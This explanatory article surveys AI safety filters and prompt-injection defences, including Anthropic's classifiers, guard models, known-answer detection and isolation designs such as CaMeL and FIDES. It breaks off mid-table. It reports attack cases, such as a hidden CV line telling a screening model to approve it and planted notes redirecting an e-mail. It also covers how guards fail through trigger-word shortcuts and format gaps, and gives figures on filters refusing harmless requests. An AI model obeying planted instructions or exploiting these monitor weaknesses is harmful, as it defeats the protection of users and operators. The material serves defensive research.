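# Safety checks that must take in the content they exist to block

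## How a safety check comes into contact with what it blocks

Companies that run artificial intelligence systems use safety checks, which are safeguards that inspect text, data, a model or a request and give a verdict. Examples include a filter on what people ask a chatbot, a monitor that watches an automated agent, a screen on training material, and an evaluation of what a finished model knows. The hazard is the content a check exists to stop, such as instructions for making a weapon, a message written to trick a machine, or an illegal image. Most checks have to come into contact with the hazard to work. A filter has to read a dangerous request before it can block it, its makers need examples of such requests to build it, and somebody has to send it more of them to test it. Exposure means that the check, or a person who builds or tests it, comes into contact with the hazard in a form that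 could do harm.

### A filter on a chatbot

Most people might use a chatbot for homework, letters and code, while a few ask it for help with chemical weapons. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers make such a model by running it over a very large collection of text, the training data, and adjusting billions of internal numbers, the weights, until its continuations resemble that text. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use, and they contain whatever the model picked up from its training data, including dangerous knowledge. When the model processes a prompt, it also computes intermediate numbers called activations, which differ from prompt to prompt and which the system normally discards after use.

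Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but some users find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past this training. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, therefore put a separate filter around its model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which consists of two classifiers, models that assign inputs to categories, here harmful and harmless. One classifies the prompt. The other scores the reply after every token as the chatbot writes it, and the reply stops if the score passes a threshold. Both are language models that the team adapted to the task. In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor, in which a small classifier that needs little compute reads the chatbot's activations in every conversation and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads both sides of the conversation.

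### Run time, build time and test time

Run-time exposure occurs while the check is in use. The classifier on prompts receives whatever the user typed, including text written with the filter in mind. The classifier on replies can flag a dangerous answer only after the chatbot has begun to write it, so a small fault can let part of the answer through. In an early trial, an error in the surrounding software sent testers up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, and Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent defeat of the filter to that error.

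Build-time exposure occurs because a classifier learns from labelled examples, and somebody has to supply the harmful ones. Anthropic started from written rules, the "constitution" of the paper's title, which list permitted categories, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. The rules contain no recipes. Harmful detail enters when a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse, writes questions in each category and then answers them. Another model discards any refusals. The team then enlarged the collection by translating and rewording the examples, and used the helpful-only model to write further attacks. By the time the filter is finished, the team has a stock of harmful questions and answers, along with a model that will write more on request.

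Test-time exposure follows from how people measure a check. Two numbers matter most:

Detection rate = harmful items that the check flags ÷ all harmful items

False positive rate = harmless items that the check flags ÷ all harmless items

If 100 of the 10,000 requests that reach a chatbot are harmful, and a filter flags 95 of those and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, its detection rate is 95% and its false positive rate is 1%. Slightly more than half of the flagged requests, 99 of 194, are nevertheless harmless. When harmless traffic is this dominant, a small change in the false positive rate greatly changes the number of harmless requests refused. Anthropic's first filter raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and the company reports that its successor refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. Over a million harmless requests, that is 3,800 additional refusals with the first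 filter and 500 refusals in total with the second.

A detection rate depends on which attacks are counted. In automated tests of the first filter, the chatbot without classifiers refused 14% of the attacks, so 86% succeeded. With the classifiers in place, 4.4% succeeded. The whole system therefore stopped 95.6% of all attacks, while the classifiers stopped 94.9% of the attacks that the chatbot alone would have let through. Anthropic's published figure of 95% is the second rate, rounded.

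A large sample of ordinary conversations is enough to measure a filter's false positive rate. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, so calculating it requires a supply of them. Part of Anthropic's supply came from red-teamers, people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. The company invited 405 participants to seek answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a general method that worked on all ten. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, none of them obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives, although they did obtain some harmful information. The filter in that trial was a prototype that refused far more harmless requests than the later version did, so the red-teaming result and the 0.38-point figure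 come from different filters. Anthropic has since acknowledged that a bug-bounty programme found one general method against the first-generation system. For the successor, it reports 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours, which found one serious vulnerability and, so far, no general method.

Scoring the attacks also requires hazardous material. In Sharma and colleagues' automated tests, a grading program compares each reply with a rubric, a list of the phrases and topics that a successful dangerous answer would contain, so the rubric itself comes close to being such an answer. Developers have the same problem when they test whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge, because the test questions have to cover the forget set, the facts they wanted to remove.

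### Three harms

Exposure can do harm in three ways: the content can manipulate the check, the check or its makers can leak the content, and handling the content can injure people or break the law. A remedy for one of these harms may do nothing for the others.

#### Manipulation

A check that reads hostile text may follow instructions in it. If the check is a language model, an attacker can try prompt injection, which means placing text in the inspected material so that the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker may want a verdict of "safe", or control over whatever else the check can do.

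Computer security offers a precedent. A virus scanner must open hostile files, and it runs with high privileges to inspect the whole machine. A flaw in the scanner can therefore give those privileges to an attacker. US-CERT's *Symantec and Norton Security Products Contain Critical Vulnerabilities* (2016), a US government alert, covered 24 products and included a flaw that a malicious e-mailed file could trigger with no action from the user. US-CERT had no evidence of actual attacks. When Microsoft discussed the risk in 2018, it had seen no attacks in the wild against its own scanner, now called Defender. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender vulnerabilities exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-41091, CVE-2026-45498)* (2026) describes two Defender flaws that attackers were already using, one of which could give them the highest level of access to the machine.

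#### Leakage

When a check leaks, the victims are usually people outside it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a vocabulary for this. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. He classifies such hazards partly by their effects and partly by the form in which the information travels. Among the forms, three bear directly on safety checks:

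- A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A classifier's harmful training examples and a grader's rubrics fall under this heading, to the extent that they are correct.
- An idea hazard needs no specifics, because a general idea may be all the guidance that a well-prepared person requires.
- An attention hazard arises when somebody draws notice to a particularly potent item, even one that is already public. There are countless ways of doing harm, and an adversary has to search among them. A list of what the defenders fear most shortens the search.

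In describing attention hazards, Bostrom observes that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. By that reasoning, even a list of forbidden categories reveals something, though an adversary would probably learn little from categories as broad as the examples Sharma and colleagues print. Secrecy doesn't fully solve the problem, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's paper catalogues these harms but leaves open how common or serious they are. His definition also covers only true information, so it excludes a planted instruction that misleads a monitor unless the instruction conveys a dangerous fact.

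A filter's own list of banned pages can become a hazard if it leaks. In March 2009, Wikileaks published what it said was the secret blacklist of Australia's media regulator, the ACMA, containing about 2,400 sites. Computerworld's *Australia's Web blacklist leaked*, citing reports, attributed the leak to a filter operator. Cluley, in *Has Australian list of banned websites been leaked?*, explained that the government had been giving its blacklist to internet providers studying how to filter the content, and wrote that such a list, if public, would amount to a telephone directory of illegal material. *Australian Internet 'blacklist' prompts concern* (Gelineau, 2009) reported that the government denied this was the official list, but that a manager at a dentist's office whose site appeared on it said the regulator had confirmed the entry. Even if the published list was not official, every company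 that runs this type of filter needs the blacklist, and any of them could leak it.

A check can also contain hazardous information without storing a list of what it blocks. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes a demonstration in which researchers took a drug-design system that normally avoids toxic molecules and made it propose them instead.

#### Injury and illegality

People who handle hazardous content can suffer from it directly. Content moderators review posts reported by users or automated systems, including graphic violence and sexual abuse as well as ordinary spam. They often have about 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and may make thousands in one shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. Moderators report anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, including intrusive memories of what they saw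 (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*). Much of the evidence on such harm comes from longer-established professions, such as the police and social work, where research has linked exposure to other people's suffering with secondary trauma.

Red-teamers do work related to that of moderators, but it may be harder because they have to create disturbing content instead of receiving what others have made. A red-teamer has to think of the content, get a model to produce it, document the result and how harmful it could be, and then start again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* draws this comparison and cites four red-teamers from Meta who asked the audience at a 2024 hacker convention to "be kind to your red teams!"

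The way content is presented may matter as well as the content itself. Bostrom uses the term "evocation hazard" for the risk that a vivid description will set off mental processes that a dry account of the same event does not. The remedy that Lewitzka and colleagues examine changes the presentation by altering the images that moderators look at.

People who handle the material can face legal risk as well as injury. In many countries it is a crime merely to possess some kinds of content, above all images of child sexual abuse, and a tester's good intentions are not necessarily a defence.

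### Removing exposure and moving it

Designers have found many ways to distance a check, or its makers, from the hazard. Some designs remove the exposure, so that the hazard no longer reaches anyone or anything that it could harm or that could leak it. Others move the exposure to another component, person or institution.

Microsoft responded to flaws in its virus scanner by moving the exposure to hostile files into a less privileged component. It split the scanner into two layers. One keeps full privileges, and the other does the riskiest work, such as scanning untrusted files and unpacking archives, inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with few privileges. According to Microsoft, an attacker who takes over the sandboxed layer stays confined there and the rest of the machine remains safe. The privileged layer still repairs infected files, because a compromised sandbox might alter them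 in unexpected ways, and it does all the scanning if someone switches the sandbox off. Moving exposure can therefore be well worth the trouble, depending on what the newly exposed component is able to do and how much harm its compromise could cause.

Which of the two a design achieves depends on what the check takes in, who or what still holds the hazard, and whether the hazard can harm the check or the holder, or leak from either. The holder is the easiest to overlook because it is often outside the system that the designers describe. For the chatbot filter, the holders outside the classifiers are the unrestricted model that wrote the training examples and whoever keeps the rubrics.

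## Language models that read hostile text in order to screen it

A recruiter might use a language model to score job applications. The software sends the model an instruction to judge whether a CV meets the requirements, followed by the CV. If a candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, the model may comply. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025. The model is meant to check candidates, but a candidate can influence it through the CV it is supposed to judge.

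### Instructions and data in one stream

Web developers have long had a similar problem. Many websites store information in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, the visitor can type part of a command and the database will run it. Developers can prevent this attack, called SQL injection, by using parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database always treats the text as data. According to David C, SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, peaked around 2010 and is now rare.

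Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. The software joins the developer's instructions and the outside document into one prompt, which the model continues as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where the document begins, but the marks are only more tokens. They can also train the model to prioritise their own instructions, which makes it less likely to follow planted instructions but doesn't rule it out. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable", doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully fixed, and warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" it.

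Guard models are separate models that label another model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. They receive more hostile text than most models because every attack on the system has to pass through them. The damage a planted instruction can do inside a guard depends on what the guard can output and what the surrounding software does with that output.

### A judge that finds and removes planted text

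Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, put an ordinary language model in front of an agent, a model that carries out tasks by using tools such as e-mail or a bank account. The procedure has four steps:

1. A tool returns some text, such as a list of transactions, and the software sends it to the guard before the agent sees it.
2. The guard answers whether the text contains a planted instruction and, if so, copies out the passage.
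3. The software looks for that passage in the original and deletes it. Models often change spaces and punctuation when they copy, so the software searches for the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them.
4. The agent receives the remaining text and carries on with the user's task.

The guard has no tools, so an attacker who took control of it with a planted instruction could not use it to send an e-mail or make a payment. The attacker could still make it report that hostile text is clean, or mark a harmless passage for deletion. Deletion would leave the agent working from an incomplete document, which could matter a good deal if the missing passage was a payment record.

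Shi and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with simulated agents for banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack. The benchmark has 629 pairings of an ordinary user task with an attacker's goal. They tried four well-known attack styles on each pairing and counted the goal as achieved if any of the four worked. Against an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with no defence, the attacks succeeded 54.53% of the time. With a second copy of GPT-4.1 as the guard, none succeeded. The guard missed 0.13% of the contaminated texts and wrongly flagged 0.56% of the clean ones.

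The same model followed planted instructions in more than half of the cases when it was doing a task for a user, but recognised nearly all of them when it was asked only to look for them. A guard's accuracy can also depend on its prompt. Adding a definition of prompt injection to the older GPT-3.5's prompt cut the share of contaminated texts it missed from 60.24% to 15.74%, but raised its false alarm rate from 0.06% to 11.24%.

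A public benchmark may end up in a model's training data, which would inflate the results. Shi and colleagues checked for this by giving GPT-4.1 the beginnings of AgentDojo's texts and comparing its continuations with the originals. Only 3.5% were closely similar, so memorisation probably explains little of the result. The team also ran a program that revised its attacks based on how well earlier ones had worked, and it achieved 0.34% of the attackers' goals against the guarded agent.

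### A classifier that can only label

Meta has taken nearly the opposite approach with Prompt Guard 2, a pair of small classifiers that anyone can download after accepting the licence. The larger has a core of 86 million weights and the smaller 22 million. Both are encoders, models that score a passage on a fixed set of labels, here "benign" and "malicious", instead of continuing it with new text. According to Meta's documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the models "output only labels" and need no prompt. The developer passes text to the classifier, and the developer's software blocks the text if its "malicious" score is too high.

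An attacker can at worst make such a classifier assign the wrong label, because it cannot write a message, call a tool or choose a passage for deletion. It also has no instruction for an attacker to override. Mozilla.ai, which publishes open-source software for comparing guards, even says in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* that encoders "cannot be jailbroken". But the attacker still chooses the text that the classifier scores, and Mozilla.ai adds that encoders may be open to older kinds of adversarial attack, in which carefully altered input causes a classifier to make a mistake.

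The model card for Meta's classifier *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* defines a text as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to work. The first version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped that label because the category was too broad to be useful.

On a private benchmark of English jailbreaks, the larger model caught 97.5% of attacks with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts. The smaller model caught 88.7%, and the first version of Prompt Guard caught 21.2%. These figures cover users who attack a chatbot directly. Meta used AgentDojo to test attacks planted in text that an agent reads, and reported that the larger model prevented 81.2% of them while reducing the agent's usefulness by 3%.

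Outsiders cannot repeat the private test, and results elsewhere vary widely. Mozilla.ai's documentation page, *Prompt Guard 2*, gives measurements on three other test sets. The classifier caught 97.3% of the attacks in one and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the harmless prompts in another. On the third it had an F1 score of 0.24. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A score of 0.24 means that the classifier missed at least three quarters of the attacks, that at least three quarters of its alarms were false, or both. One possible reason is that the people who labelled that test set defined attacks more broadly than Meta does.

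Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments and scan them in parallel. A document of about 10,000 tokens becomes 20 segments. If each segment of a harmless document independently had a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, the document would have an 18% chance of triggering at least one. A false-alarm rate that seems low for short prompts may therefore be too high for long reports or web pages.

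Building the classifier also required exposure to hostile text. Meta trained it on public collections of attacks, planted instructions that its team generated, and material from red-teaming earlier versions. Developers who adopt the finished classifier don't need such material unless they adapt it to their own application, which Meta recommends.

### A model that has to repeat a secret

Known-answer detection makes use of a language model's tendency to follow planted text. The software invents a random string, places an instruction to repeat it in front of the suspicious text, and gives both to a language model. If the text contains no instructions, the model should repeat the string. If the string is missing from the output, the model has probably followed something in the text, and the software raises the alarm. In symbols, the rule is:

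Flag *x* if *k* does not appear in *g*(*s* + *x*)

Here *x* is the text under inspection, *k* is the secret string, *s* is the instruction to repeat it, and *g* is the model that reads them together. The secret must be random because an attacker who knew it could predict the right answer.

A planted instruction may make the screening model write almost anything, but the software checks the output only for the secret string and never acts on the rest. The hostile text therefore first reaches a model whose obedience to the attacker does little harm and also reveals the attack. If the screening model wrongly passes a text, the model behind it receives the full planted instruction.

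Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, took the idea further by training the detector to be more vulnerable to prompt injection. In each round, the team searches for planted text that would both escape the current detector and take control of the model it protects. They then adjust the detector so that it fails to repeat the secret after reading such text but repeats it after reading clean text. Three rounds were enough, and took about three hours on one graphics processor. Liu and colleagues also tried two models trained to resist planted instructions, and both made poor detectors.

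The tests covered seven language tasks, including spam detection and summarising, and used nine existing kinds of attack and 35,700 contaminated texts. An untrained model using the secret-string method raised false alarms on 1% to 10% of clean texts, depending on the task, and missed up to 21% of contaminated texts under the strongest of these attacks. DataSentinel raised false alarms on at most 1% of clean texts in any task and missed at most 7% of contaminated texts in any combination of task and attack.

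Shi and colleagues later ran DataSentinel on AgentDojo, where it missed 48.78% of contaminated texts but raised false alarms on only 0.10% of clean ones. Three researchers worked on both papers, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the poor result. Liu and colleagues had trained the detector on short news texts with a summarising task, and the output of an agent's tools may have been too different from that training data.

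The method can also give false alarms on legitimate instructions. Somebody who pastes a document into a chatbot may include a note on how to process it, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel may treat the note as an attack. They suggest giving the detector more context, such as the earlier conversation. Ordinary e-mail could cause the same problem, because much of it consists of requests from one person to another.

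### What trained guards learn

A classifier learns whatever separates the attacks from the harmless examples in its training data, which may not be what its makers intended. If many of the attacks contain the word "ignore", it may score well by checking for that word alone. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested five guards for this problem using only harmless text, so every alarm was false. They ran 3,978 ordinary prompts and another 113 that contained words common in attacks, then removed those words from the 113 and ran them again.

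| Guard | False alarms on ordinary prompts | False alarms on prompts with trigger words | False alarms after removing the trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns make the fairer comparison because they use nearly the same prompts. Removing the trigger words eliminated more than half of ProtectAI v2's false alarms and reduced Prompt Guard 2's from about 13 to about two. Lakera Guard still flagged almost half of the prompts, and Deepset hardly changed, so trigger words cannot fully explain those two guards' false alarms. Deepset also flagged most of the ordinary prompts. With only 113 prompts, small differences between guards mean little.

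Li and colleagues found another shortcut in models trained to resist injection without a separate guard. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Before such training, Meta's Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time. After training with a method called StruQ, it refused the second question 90% of the time and the first only 6%. In collections of attacks, the planted instruction usually comes after the legitimate task, so the model had apparently learned to reject whatever came later.

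The format of a document can matter as much as its wording. Mozilla.ai tested ten classifiers on attacks hidden in e-mails and in tables. Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks in e-mails but only 2% of those in tables, and ProtectAI v2 caught 58% and 4%. Deepset caught essentially all of them in both formats, but its published precision implies that it also flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. Only PIGuard did well on both, catching 96% and 94%, though about a fifth of its alarms in the e-mail test were false.

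A guard model that treats the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack will wrongly flag some text from people who write about computer security, and possibly from anyone whose job involves editing instructions. It may also score misleadingly well on a benchmark full of familiar attack phrases, where this shortcut works. Tests therefore need harmless examples that resemble attacks, and attacks in formats missing from the training data.

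### Simple readers and capable ones

Encoders are harder to instruct than models that write text, but they are also worse at interpreting it. The request "pay this invoice" may be what the user wanted or an attack, depending on who wrote it and what the agent is supposed to be doing. A capable model can compare the request with the user's task, but Prompt Guard 2, an encoder, receives one string of text and checks it for explicit attempts to override instructions.

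Shi and colleagues' results on AgentDojo allow a direct comparison. DeBERTa in the table is a small encoder made by ProtectAI, of the same general type as Prompt Guard 2.

| Guard | False alarms on clean text | Contaminated text missed | Attack goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.53% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 6.84% |
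| DeBERTa | 28.41% | 22.03% | 18.92% |
| DataSentinel | 0.10% | 48.78% | 38.63% |

The team also compared three sizes of one model family, Alibaba's Qwen3, as the guard in PromptArmor. The smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, flagged 62.57% of clean texts. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning first, it instead missed 75.71% of contaminated texts. With 8 billion weights, the guard missed 26.59% without reasoning and 15.78% with it. At 32 billion, both kinds of error were close to zero, with or without reasoning. A small model that writes text therefore makes a poor judge, because an attacker can still give it instructions and it is not capable enough to be accurate.

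A model's age matters as well as its size. Liu and colleagues directly asked Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, whether texts contained planted instructions, and it flagged 89% to 100% of the clean ones. Many researchers had concluded from such results that prompting an ordinary model would not work for screening. Shi and colleagues attribute that belief to older models and poorly designed prompts, and their figures support this explanation.

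Known-answer detection escapes part of the trade-off because the model that reads the text only has to readily follow injected instructions. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, a model with one billion weights had nearly the same accuracy as one with seven billion. However, DataSentinel's result on AgentDojo suggests that a model that follows injected instructions in one setting may not do so in another.

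More capable guards are also slower and more expensive to run. Prompt Guard 2's larger model takes 92 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens on a data-centre chip, and the smaller one takes 19. A guard as large as the agent may nearly double the computation for every document the agent reads. The expense is probably justified for an agent that can make payments. A service that screens millions of short messages may be able to afford only a small classifier, perhaps backed by a larger model, as in Anthropic's newer filter.

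### Whether a filter could ever be complete

Determined attackers have got past most published detectors. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that better engineering cannot fix this for some models. Their main theorem is that, for any source of harmless prompts that is varied enough, there is a language model, and a source of prompts that draw harmful output from it, such that no prompt filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

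The theorem rests on three assumptions. The first is that the filter has much less computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic because a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and somebody would then have to make the filter itself safe. The second is that the filter works from outside the model. Its makers may try prompts on the model while building the filter, but the filter in use does not have full access to the model's weights and design. The third, which comes from cryptography, is that some puzzles take a set amount of computation to solve and allow no shortcut, even for somebody with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have good candidates for such puzzles but no proof that they are secure.

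Ball and colleagues prove in a further theorem that a filter on replies can fail even if it has more computing power than the model, when the harm in a reply is itself difficult to judge. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. They also find barriers for filters that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it, provided that certain methods of watermarking text are secure.

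These results show that a model with the troublesome property can exist, but not that today's chatbots have it. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography that seemed artificial have often led to real attacks. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from a system on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. This is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it does not measure how often a filter will fail on ordinary traffic.

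The main theorem assumes that the filter is weaker than the model it guards and operates outside it. Prompt Guard 2 in front of a large model fits these assumptions well. The theorem does not apply when GPT-4.1 guards another copy of GPT-4.1, because the filter is no weaker than the model. Activation probes also fall outside the assumptions, because they read a model's internal computations. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee from small external filters, but it does not establish how useful such a filter can be.

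### The case for imperfect filters

Defenders of imperfect filters argue that a filter can be worth running even if it doesn't stop every attacker. Microsoft Azure's *Prompt Guard 86M*, a catalogue page for the first version of Meta's classifier, argues that less motivated attackers tend to fall back on common techniques that are easy to detect. It adds that more capable attackers must find text that both passes the classifier and works on the model behind it, which leaves them fewer options than either obstacle would alone.

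*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system from Meta that builds on this idea. It combines Prompt Guard 2 with a second guard that inspects an agent's written reasoning for signs that it has strayed from the user's task, and a third that scans the agent's code for security flaws. Meta uses the system in its own products. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the layered guards cut the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%.

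If two guards each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks will pass both. That tenfold reduction is valuable, but guards trained on the same public collections of attacks are likely to miss some of the same ones. Each extra guard also adds false alarms, and a guard that reads an agent's reasoning is another language model exposed to text that an attacker may have influenced.

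How hard an attack is depends on what happens after a failed attempt. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each independent try needs 100 tries on average, which is not much of an obstacle if a program can make them unnoticed. If the operator keeps records and investigates, each try is a chance to catch the attacker. David C recommends logging enough to detect repeated attempts, including failed uses of tools, because attackers will probably have to refine their text before it works.

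David C puts more weight on limiting what a model can do after an attack has succeeded, using ordinary software whose rules the planted text cannot change. One suggestion is to give a model processing somebody's text no more privileges than that person has. An agent reading a stranger's e-mail would then have no access to the company's payment system, so an instruction that got past the filter could not move any money. Architectures that isolate untrusted text apply the same principle to the design of the whole system.

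## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides

An email assistant has to read messages from strangers and also send its own. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models, so that the one with the tools never sees a stranger's text. He assumed that an attacker would sometimes take control of the other model, and designed the system to limit the resulting damage.

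### Two models and a controller

The privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to use. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the message, which the controller stores as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the output as $VAR2, and notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show $VAR2 to the user. It uses the two variable names throughout and never receives the text of the e-mail or the summary. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can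 then check that the output is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The user still reads the summary, which an attacker may have influenced and which could persuade them to paste private data into a website. He also doubted that asking users to approve each action would help much, because they would soon learn to click "OK" without reading.

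### CaMeL: from a request to a checked program

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe a further weakness in the pattern and a system called CaMeL that they designed to correct it. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model can plan this without opening the notes. But the quarantined model has to find the address in them, and a planted line could make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then send the document to the attacker without having seen the planted text.

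CaMeL turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of the language Python. Simplified, the program for Bob's document would look like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = quarantined_model("Find Bob's e-mail address", notes)
name     = quarantined_model("Find the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
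```

The system then works as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the whole program from the user's request and a description of the tools, before anything opens the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It labels the notes with their source and the people allowed to read them.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address and the document's name. The program can require an answer in a particular format, such as an e-mail address.
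4. The interpreter keeps track of which values came from which others, so the address and the name both inherit the labels of the notes.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. A policy for e-mail might permit sending only to a trusted recipient, or only to somebody allowed to read the attachment. If the check fails, the system can block the action or ask the user.

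A planted line in the notes can change the address but cannot add a sixth line to the program. The policy has to catch the false address. Bob's real address comes from the same notes and carries the same labels, so the interpreter cannot use their origin to distinguish them. It needs a list of known addresses, a record of who may read the document, or a decision from the user. If the planted line instead makes the quarantined model name a different document that Bob is also allowed to read, a policy of this kind will allow the wrong document to be sent.

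On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for PromptArmor, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the users' tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomes the design because it doesn't rely on another model to recognise attacks. He argues that a detector with a 99% success rate fails as a security measure, since attackers will look for the 1% it misses. He adds that the design can also protect privacy, because a smaller quarantined model could read the user's documents on the user's own machine, while the company that runs the privileged model receives only the request.

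### Labels that travel with the data

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a computer security method that labels data, carries the labels through every computation and checks them before the data can have an effect. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system built on this method. In FIDES, each piece of data has an integrity label, such as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, such as the list of people who may read it. A result computed from several pieces of data is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and only people who may read all of them may read the result.

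Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker in it. Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered e-mail. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both messages, the permitted readers of anything it writes are:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore cannot send its reply to Marco without asking Alex. In general, FIDES can allow a message only if every recipient is on the list of permitted readers. A separate policy allows consequential actions only when nothing untrusted has influenced the choice of action.

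Under that second policy, an ordinary agent loses the use of its more powerful tools as soon as it reads one stranger's e-mail, because its whole conversation becomes untrusted. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted results into variables, as Willison's controller does, while leaving trusted results visible to the planning model. That model chooses one step at a time, whereas CaMeL's writes the complete program in advance.

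Sometimes the next step depends on what the untrusted text contains. A user might ask the agent to check three e-mails and create a calendar entry if one of them proposes a meeting. FIDES can have a quarantined model read the e-mails and answer yes or no, and show the planner only that answer. Costa and colleagues rank types of answer by how much information they can carry, from yes or no, to a choice from a list, to free text. A policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source because one bit is too little to contain an instruction.

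The team tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of users' tasks completed when there was no attack.

| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

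Adding labels and policies to an ordinary agent cut average task completion across the four settings from 84% to 42%, and the variables in FIDES raised it to 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Some of the failures were intentional refusals, because many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and doing what it says, which the policy forbids.

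Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. Two of their choices favour the last result. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a company labelling its own data has no such list of attacks to work from. They also left out attacks that only altered a piece of text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything confidential. They acknowledge that a planted instruction could still make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

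### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

Many applications don't need an agent that can write programs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build more limited agents. In all six, once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still influence |
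|---|---|---|
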